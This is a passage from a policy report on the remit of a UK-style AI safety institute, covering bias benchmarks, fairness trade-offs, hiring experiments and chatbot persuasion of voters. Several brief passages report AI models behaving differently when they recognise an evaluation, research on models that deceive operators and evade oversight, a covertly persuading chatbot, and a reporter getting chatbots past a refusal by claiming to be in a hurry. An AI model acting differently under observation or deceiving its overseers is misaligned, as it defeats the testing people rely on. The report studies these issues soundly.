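Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). The effect disappeared in the third and largest study, where participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they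 had read.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that alarming headlines make the public forget about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a person can worry about two dangers at once, but an evaluator that spends a salary on a virologist can't also spend it on a sociologist. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

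Such an effect would be hard to show even if it existed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into premises and examines, for each supposed effect, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it drew attention away from current harms. For instance, some critics blame this talk for the hype and investment around AI, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. The paper accepts that some distraction could occur when people discuss only future systems and play down current harms.

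AISI's history doesn't fit the distraction claim well. The minister who took bias off its agenda cited national security and crime, and AISI started working on societal resilience in the same year.

### What frontier models make worse

AISI's second criterion favours risks that grow as models improve. Cyberattacks and biological weapons clearly qualify. Brookings cited a 2024 RAND study that found some evidence that the models of the time were no more help than the internet to an unskilled person trying to build a biological weapon. By early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, as quoted in the Hyperdimensional essay. AISI has since tested models that can complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

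Several societal harms also qualify. A model that can do more of a job can replace more of the people who do it. Overreliance may also increase as models improve, because people have more reason to trust a system that is usually right and so are less likely to catch its mistakes. Albergotti objects that AI is only automation, and that every earlier wave of automation also affected society. The harms are therefore likely to be of familiar kinds, but a government can't infer from earlier waves how large they will be this time.

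Bias has a more doubtful claim, because the evidence covers only one kind of prejudice: larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English. An evaluator that tests every new frontier model is well placed to look for a wider pattern, since it could repeat the same bias tests on each model and compare the results over time.

### What a state can do that others can't

AISI's third criterion concerns who is best placed to deliver solutions, but the argument for a narrow remit depends on who is best placed to test. For weapons, the case that this is the government is very strong. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It also works with the Home Office and law enforcement to map how criminals could plausibly use frontier models. A university biologist can write hard questions about pathogens, but won't know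 which steps the intelligence agencies think a particular hostile group can't complete. The answers may also be too dangerous to keep on a university's computers.

Loss of control fits this criterion less well. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research already study how models deceive people and evade oversight, and most of that work requires access to the model but not to secrets. A strict reading of the third criterion would therefore separate loss of control from weapons, although a security-only remit covers both.

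The state also has a duty to protect people's rights. It has to obey its own equality laws, and in the welfare case it runs the biased model itself. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly or primarily responsible for addressing most of the 24 risks. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and at most moderately responsible.

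This duty is a reason for the state to make sure that someone tests, but that need not be the frontier evaluator. A government can also protect rights through courts and regulators, or by paying universities to run the tests.

In some societal research, though, the state has an advantage because it holds records that outside researchers often can't get, or wait a long time for. A benefits agency's records would show which claimants a model flagged and how many of them had done nothing wrong. Tax and employment records can show who lost income after an industry adopted AI. Brookings adds that only a government agency has the authority to bring companies, academics and officials together to agree on what to measure, and this applies to bias as much as to weapons.

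There is also a precedent. According to Brookings, NIST has since 2017 evaluated facial recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, and has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. So the agency that houses the American evaluator has tested AI for unequal performance for years, and it didn't need classified knowledge or legal compulsion. Face recognition is an easy case, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, whereas career advice has no such answer key. Still, it is hard to argue that this sort of work is foreign to a technical state body. (Whether people would trust a government to judge bias in a chatbot's political answers is a separate problem.)

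Even the Hyperdimensional essay says the American institute should eventually work on more than catastrophic risks. A hospital considering an AI system to update health records has no objective way to check whether the system is reliable enough. The institute couldn't write tests for every industry, but it could publish tools and guidelines, and perhaps pay others to write the tests.

### What developers and outsiders already test

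AISI's published criteria leave out one consideration that matters a great deal when money is short: whether anyone else is already doing the work. The best evidence on this comes from Reuel and colleagues, who collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them from outside researchers. They looked for seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, and scored each report from 0 to 3 on each:

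- 0 if it reported no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias;
- 2 for concrete results without enough detail about the method;
- 3 for enough detail to understand or repeat the evaluation.

For environmental and financial costs, they adapted the scale to cover details such as the hardware used.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. When Reuel and colleagues fitted a statistical model controlling for organisation type, country, year and other factors, the gap remained clear in six of the seven categories. In the seventh, the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, they found no third-party evaluations. In the model, a third-party evaluation of bias had roughly 38 times the odds of a higher score than a developer's own report.

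Developers reported nothing about bias in 125 of the 186 release reports (67%) and nothing about privacy in 83%. Reporting on bias has also declined. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release, and Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. The decline has not been steady, however, as the average score for bias reporting rose from 0.32 for the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 for the 11 released in the third.

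Ten interviews, mostly with people at companies and non-profits that build or evaluate models, help explain the pattern. An employee of an American company said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, it was "something we downplay". The employee also said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. An academic said that companies pay more attention to toxic content than to bias because they see toxic content as a greater risk to their reputation.

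The contrast between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates the difference between developers and outsiders. Reuel and colleagues found the outside evaluations by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias nearly always contained a detailed evaluation of bias. A developer that ignored bias scored zero and lowered the developers' average, while a university that ignored it had no paper to score. The scores also measure what is reported rather than the quality of the tests, so a company could run excellent bias tests and still score low if it didn't publish the results.

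Existing outside work on bias gives some support to a narrow remit. The researchers collected 465 third-party results on bias, each for one model from one source, so outsiders are already testing for it. If universities can do this work through a public interface and publish their methods in full, another bias benchmark from the state would add little. Universities can't replace the weapons testers this way.

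But outsiders usually have to wait until a model is public, and they can't see the training data, internal test results or usage records that developers withhold. Dudfield's objection to the renaming is strongest on this point, since nobody outside the company can trace a bias to its source without knowing something about the data. Developers can also be slow to publish. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without an accompanying report, and the company's fairness results appeared about a year and a half later. Outside researchers also concentrate on popular models, so less prominent ones get far less scrutiny.

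The gap is therefore more in access and disclosure than in the tests available. Adding bias to AISI's remit would only partly close it, because AISI depends on the same companies' goodwill. Reuel and colleagues recommend requiring developers to disclose more, funding independent evaluators and building shared systems to collect their results. A government could do all of this without changing its frontier evaluator's remit.

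Their figures also don't cover elections, unemployment or the concentration of power, because they left out impacts that depend on how people use a model. These harms may well be more neglected than bias. A graduate student can test a chatbot for stereotypes in an afternoon, but can't find out which executives have access to a version without safeguards, or match a company's usage data to tax records.

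Weapons and cyberattacks have the strongest claim on a state evaluator, since they meet all three of AISI's criteria and outsiders can't easily take over the work. Among societal harms, large-scale job losses and the concentration of power have a stronger claim than bias, although bias has been at the centre of the political argument. Experts think the first two could become catastrophic, more capable models are likely to make them worse, and governments can obtain evidence about them that universities can't. Somebody with a right to see developers' internal results should still check them for bias, but it needn't be the team that tests for biological weapons risks.

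## Measuring bias in AI models

AISI, or any other public body that tests frontier models for bias, needs to know what the tests can detect. Researchers mainly use stereotype benchmarks, paired prompts and comparisons of error rates. Each method can reveal real differences in how a model treats people, but recent experiments show that the size of a difference, and sometimes its direction, depends on how testers set up the task.

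### How the tests work

A stereotype benchmark is a fixed set of questions designed to test whether a model relies on stereotypes in its answers. *BBQ* (Parrish et al., 2021), one of the best known, has 58,492 examples. Each scenario comes in two versions. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old meet the new members of a book club, and the model has to say who was forgetful. Nobody could tell from the text, so a model that names the 78-year-old is relying on a stereotype. The other version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember some members' names, so a model that still picks the older person is following the stereotype despite the evidence.

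Although developers' reporting on bias has generally declined, some still publish results on this benchmark. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of the others correctly, and its mistakes showed almost no lean towards stereotypes. Claude Opus 5 also scored 100% on the ambiguous questions, so those questions cannot distinguish the two models. The questions have been public since 2021, so models may have learned them in training. A good score is also weak evidence that a model would treat job applicants fairly, because a prejudice could slightly lower an applicant's rating without affecting the model's answers on the benchmark.

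A paired test, which changes only a name or another sign of group membership, can use yes-or-no decisions about whom to interview instead of scores. Most pairs get the same decision twice, so the result depends on the pairs that don't. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 24,024 pairs of applications. In 953 pairs, it accepted only the candidate with a typically White name, and in 443 only the candidate with a typically Black name:

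gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

To compare error rates, testers count how many qualified people the model rejects in each group, and how many unqualified people it accepts. This can reveal harm that a paired test misses. A model that marks down career breaks will give two identical CVs the same score whether the name is Anna or Adam, but it will still reject more qualified women, because more women take breaks to care for children. However, testers must already know who is qualified, and an employer's past decisions may reflect the prejudices of the people who made them.

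### Defining bias before scoring it

A bias score is useful only if the test has validity, meaning that it measures what its makers say it measures. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, compare the task to measuring democracy or ideology. Nobody can observe such things directly, and people disagree about what they are. Testers should therefore settle on a definition before they start scoring. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from political science with four levels:

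1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by a word such as "bias".
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition, which says which groups it covers and what observable signs count.
3. The instruments are the questions, scoring rules and instructions that testers use to look for those signs.
4. The measurements are the resulting scores.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A tester chooses the groups, defines demeaning text and lists countable signs of it, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. People with no technical training can still object at this stage. For example, a disabled person might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Few outsiders can see what is missing once the definition exists only in software.

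Wallach and colleagues argue that two widely used benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, skip the second level. Their makers defined a stereotype broadly and left paid online workers to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that StereoSet covers some categories much more thoroughly than others, so a model can improve its overall score while remaining biased about religion or gender.

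Even when a test gives a clear result, people can disagree about whether it shows bias. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models fictional requests for financial help. The models favoured people who had been laid off over people who had lost a job through drinking. The cause of hardship mattered roughly ten times as much as race or gender. Many people would make the same judgement, but others would call it prejudice against people with an addiction.

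Not every definition is so contested. American, British and EU law already forbids employers to reject people because of their race or sex, so a tester who changes only the name on a CV doesn't have to invent a standard. (Political slant is harder, since people don't agree on what a neutral answer would be.)

### Why fairness standards conflict

Comparing error rates has another problem, which a better definition can't fix. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. In group A, 50% are qualified, and in group B, 20% are. A screening model passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

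| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 100 | 160 |
| Everyone who passes | 500 | 320 |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The model's error rates are equal, so a qualified person has the same chance of passing in either group. But four in five of the people who pass in group A are qualified, compared with only half in group B. An employer who interviews everyone who passed might come to distrust all the candidates from group B, including the 160 who are qualified.

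The model's designers could try to make a pass equally reliable in both groups. If 160 qualified people from group B still pass, only 40 unqualified people can, which is 5% of the unqualified applicants in that group. An unqualified person in group A would then be four times as likely to pass as one in group B. The designers could instead pass 500 people from each group, but group B has only 200 qualified applicants, so at most 40% of its 500 would be qualified.

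The formula behind the table shows why this happens:

share of those passing who are qualified = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of the group that is qualified, t is the share of qualified people who pass, and f is the share of unqualified people who pass. If two groups have the same t and f but different p, the reliability of a pass must also differ between them, unless no unqualified person ever passes.

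Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, demonstrated this conflict for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for numerical scores. They considered three conditions:

- A given score means the same probability in every group, which statisticians call calibration.
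- People who turn out to be positive cases have the same average score in every group.
- People who turn out to be negative cases have the same average score in every group.

All three can hold only if the groups have the same proportion of positive cases or the predictions are perfect.

An evaluator that compares error rates therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters, which depends on whom a mistake would harm. For the benefits agency, the most important figure may be how many honest claimants it investigates in each group. A lender may care more about whether a score predicts default equally well for everyone. But a score calibrated in this way can still be unfair, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains. Suppose Black and White applicants in the same postcode default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live in postcodes with more defaults. A lender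 that scores people by postcode and ignores their finances can turn away creditworthy Black applicants even though its scores are calibrated.

An evaluator could publish all the counts, as in the table, and let legislators or courts decide which inequality is unacceptable. Paired tests don't raise this conflict, because both versions of a CV describe the same qualifications.

### What the hiring experiments found

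In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use the software, according to Gao and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues' experiment also allows a comparison with how people behave in the same situation, which AISI's career-advice test lacked. In an earlier study at 108 large American companies, employers contacted applicants with typically White names 1.6 percentage points more often than similar applicants with typically Black names. Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using 6,006 real job adverts.

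GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured White names by 2.1 points, a larger gap than the human employers had shown. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, one by 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023. The results do show that the direction of bias varies between language models, so testing one model can't replace testing its successor. They also show why evaluators should look for gaps in both directions. As Gao and colleagues point out, a model that favours Black applicants also treats people unequally.

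Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that gaps in interview rates can be much larger when a test looks more like real hiring. They gave models real CVs from people in information technology, with names that signalled race and sex, and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps were below 2 percentage points. They then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

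With these additions, the gap reached as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For one model from the French company Mistral, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The effects were hard to predict. When Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash received a description of Meta and had to answer yes or no, they favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models explained their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the researchers added the 10% limit. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

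The models' explanations didn't reveal their bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Deleting names wouldn't have removed the bias, since some models also favoured applicants who belonged to alumni groups from historically Black colleges.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, so 12 points isn't an estimate for current hiring software. The more important finding is that a model can pass a simple bias test and fail a realistic one, even when clearly instructed not to discriminate.

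A screening model can treat racial groups equally and still choose candidates no better than a coin toss would. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore also tested whether models could identify the better candidate. They generated CVs from 186 job descriptions, then added or removed qualifications so that they knew which of two CVs was stronger. When the CVs differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose the stronger one 83% to 90% of the time. Llama 3.3 did so only 44% to 50% of the time, mostly because it declined to choose.

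When one candidate was stronger, the models overrated weaker candidates of each race and sex at similar rates. But when the candidates were equally qualified and the models had to choose, they tended to pick White men least often, though GPT-5 was close to even. The same model can therefore appear fair when testers compare error rates but biased when they make it choose between equally qualified candidates.

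Evidence from other countries is thinner. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes conflicting results from India. In one study, models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. Another study changed the names in interview transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region, and found no significant effect. Participants in Singapore's exercise looked for stereotypes, not for unequal treatment of applicants.

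### When the test affects the answer

The results of a bias test can depend as much on its format as on its subject. In Lukk's experiment, models favoured minority claimants when rating requests for money one at a time, but placed some minority groups lower when ranking requests side by side. Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several people. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, the models split the money almost equally, with a racial gap of $36. When Lukk disguised the purpose of the test by also varying the claimants' circumstances, the gap was $121.

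This may be because the models recognised the obvious test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that making prompts resemble a bias evaluation changed the measured gender bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined a different bias, in which a model's own values affect its answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced that bias in almost every model that received it.

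In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for Lukk's reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a gap that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

A result like this is informative only if the test could have found a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted differences of known size in the triage rankings. Their method measured a large difference of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably detect small ones. For hiring, a larger sample allowed them to rule out a ranking penalty as big as the largest that Lukk had reported, but they couldn't do so for lending or triage.

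They also asked the models about the purpose of the request. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when the applications were identical except for the names, but only about 2% of the time when the test was disguised. In the obvious tests, the models ranked every applicant equally. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal rankings don't show that the models were hiding a prejudice.

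The order of the applications also affected the rankings. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to any demographic gap. A tester who always listed one group first could mistake this order effect for discrimination.

The experiment is good evidence that these newer models treat names almost equally in simple tasks. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts without company details, so their result doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks's. Names are also a weak signal of race. Lukk cites research in which models expressed positive views of African Americans openly, but strongly negative ones when only a speaker's dialect indicated race. A model could pass every test based on names and still rate an applicant lower for the way they write.

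### Security tests have similar problems

If these measurement problems were reason enough for governments not to test for bias, they would also rule out much security testing.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, without its usual safeguards, could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range that the company associates with higher risk, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because models may recognize that they are being evaluated. Even mathematics benchmarks have validity problems. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that some scores depend on how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data.

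Some security tests have an important advantage over bias tests. A single success is enough to show that a model can break into a certain kind of network, however artificial the prompt. Bias concerns what a model usually does, so testers need to know what ordinary requests look like. But work on loss of control also depends on what models tend to do. To find out whether a model will deceive its operators, testers have to define deception and make the test realistic enough to bring it out. A government could reasonably give deception priority over bias because the consequences might be worse, but not on the grounds that deception is easy to measure.

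### What testers can learn before release

Before a model is released, evaluators can test whether it treats otherwise identical people differently under specified conditions, and compare the result with an earlier model's or with human decisions on the same task. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several formats, planting a known difference, and checking that each group receives equivalent applications. The last check exposed a mistake in their own analysis. In one part of the experiment, Black applicants seemed to receive much lower ratings, but the two groups had been assigned different applications, and the gap almost vanished when equivalent applications were compared. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that evaluators should also include the details a real employer would provide.

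Testing early gives developers a chance to fix what testers find. Karvonen and Marks identified patterns inside four open models that corresponded to race and gender, then neutralised them while the models ran. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires white-box access, which outside testers often lack.

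Much of the eventual harm depends on choices made after a model leaves the laboratory. An employer decides what to tell the model about the company, whether it should rate or rank applicants, and how many to interview. The mix of applicants determines how sharply the fairness standards conflict. Recruiters may overrule the model or defer to it. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people choosing on their own picked candidates from different racial groups equally often, but followed a biased AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

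A frontier evaluator could warn a benefits agency that a model responds differently to foreign-sounding names, but it couldn't certify that the agency's system would be fair. Somebody would have to check the system's fairness against the agency's own records, and repeat the check whenever the agency changed the model or its instructions.

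## Measuring effects on elections and public opinion

A bias test measures what a model does. To learn how chatbots affect public opinion, researchers also have to measure what people believe after talking to one. They have become good at this, and AISI has run some of the largest experiments. But these experiments measure how far a conversation moves one person's opinion, while a government worried about democratic erosion needs to know how chatbots affect an electorate.

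### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers recruit people online and ask them to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each person at random to a treatment group or a control group. People in the treatment group chat with a model that has instructions to argue for the statement. People in the control group might chat with a model about something non-political. Everybody then rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups:

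effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at 45, and the treatment group finishes at 57 and the control group at 47. The effect is 10 points rather than 12, because the control group rose 2 points without hearing any argument. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, so the persuasive conversation probably caused the 10-point difference. A follow-up survey weeks or months later shows how much of the effect has lasted.

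*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out a limit to this method. Random assignment reveals the effect of putting someone into a certain kind of conversation, but not the effect of what anyone says in it, because participants shape their own conversations. A therapist and an internet troll may draw different replies from the same rude chatbot. So these experiments are better at showing that a chatbot changes minds than at showing which of its arguments changed them.

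### What makes a chatbot persuasive

AISI and academics from Oxford and other universities carried out the largest study, which was published in *Science* (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025). The study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across conditions. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

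The researchers then looked for what made some conversations work better than others:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 points |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
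| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 points |

Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompts raised it by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than bigger models and personalised messages, which many people had worried about.

The result in the fourth row should worry a security agency most. The researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A group that can't afford a frontier model or get past its safeguards could use the same method.

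The gains came with a loss of accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* suggests this happens because a model that has to produce many facts eventually runs out of accurate ones.

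The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So a developer could probably make a persuasive chatbot more truthful without making it much less persuasive, but a campaign would have little reason to pay for the improvement.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A score of 9 or 10 points is hard to interpret without a comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who persuade professionally or in competitions. The research team again included AISI researchers.

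Researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders could win £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The researchers then showed the debaters what the AI would have written at each point in their old conversations, but the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points afterward.

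The models' advantage came from speed and volume. An average AI reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied.

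Persuasion also affected how much people gave to charity. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave about 21 pence more than the control group, compared with about 7 pence more for those who had talked to a canvasser. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that, in earlier work, effects on attitudes did not always go together with effects on behaviour. A tester who measures only opinions may therefore misidentify the most dangerous model.

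When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and participants, but they suggest that a conversation in the spring would affect an autumn election much less than one in the final weeks.

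### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people agreed to discuss a political issue with a partner that was plainly trying to persuade them. Most people use chatbots for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use.

They assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 21. (On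 a finer scale of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect.)

Part of the gap probably arose because the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, so some people may have heard very little argument in eight weeks. The open conversation probably also benefited from coming at the end, which left less time for its effect to fade. The result is no less useful for this, because both conditions also occur in real life. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

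Other evidence points the same way. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a clear effect when researchers told a model to argue for one side. It found no effect when people used a model only for information, and the results ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton asked 160 Americans to put election questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts. Each person asked with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and then off. According to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party when memory was on, by 0.10 standard deviations. Only 2 of the 576 answers to questions about how to vote made a recommendation. The differences came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

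These results are preliminary, but they show a weakness in the usual way of testing. Evaluators normally send questions through a developer's programming interface, where the model has no information about the person asking, so they would miss this slant. The slant might also leave the national vote unchanged while pushing the two sides further apart, because Democrats and Republicans get answers that lean in opposite directions.

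### What voters learn from chatbots

A chatbot can also affect an election by informing or misinforming voters. AISI tested this with a design much like that of its uplift trials, comparing the chatbot with internet search, the tool people already had. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, began with a survey in which 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot in the week before the 2024 election for information relevant to their vote.

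AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes trials with 2,858 people. Participants judged true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. They researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, then judged the claims again. Their knowledge improved almost exactly as much with either tool. This is good evidence that chatbots don't generally mislead people about politics, at least on subjects people have written about at length.

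Voting rules are harder for chatbots because they vary by state and can change between elections. In an ongoing test for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, the firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9% of all answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones.

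Microsoft replied that it had improved Copilot's election answers and was still testing them. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test ran through its programming interface. The non-profit answered that it had compared the interface with the ordinary website and got similar results. Anthropic's objection is fair in principle, since the Princeton study shows that how a tester accesses a model can change its answers. The non-profit's comparison mostly addresses this objection, though the non-profit ran it internally.

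Unlike AISI's trials, this test had no comparison with a search engine, so it can't show whether voters would have made fewer mistakes without chatbots. But graders can mark an answer such as a registration deadline right or wrong without having to define political neutrality.

NPR also ran its own small test. Five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists matching a voter's stated politics after the reporter claimed to be in a hurry. Whether that is a failure depends on what one thinks a chatbot is for. A voter who asks which candidates support abortion rights is asking a factual question, and a refusal would leave them less informed.

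### From one conversation to an election

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps: a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. Laboratory experiments mostly measure the second step, because they pay people to take the first. An estimate for a whole electorate has to include reach, and it also has to allow for fading:

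change in the total = effect on each person × share of voters reached × share of the effect that persists

As an illustration, suppose that a campaign's chatbot moves the people it talks to by 10 points, reaches 5% of voters, and that 40% of the effect lasts until election day:

10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2 points

All three inputs are assumptions, though the experiments make the first and third plausible. If the points are votes, a shift of this size would change the result of a very close election but not of most others.

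The nearest evidence on whether chatbots change votes, not just opinions, comes from experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. About one participant in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed their stated choice after talking to a chatbot, according to AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). David Rand, a senior author on the research, cautioned that a stated intention is not the same as a vote.

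Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

| Illustrative case | Effect on each person | Voters reached | Effect that persists | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, as above | 10 points | 5% | 40% | 0.2 points |
| The same, many months before the vote | 10 points | 5% | 15% | 0.08 points |
| The same as the first, with a low response rate | 10 points | 1.7% | 40% | 0.07 points |
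| Covert lean in popular chatbots | 1 point | 50% | 100% | 0.5 points |

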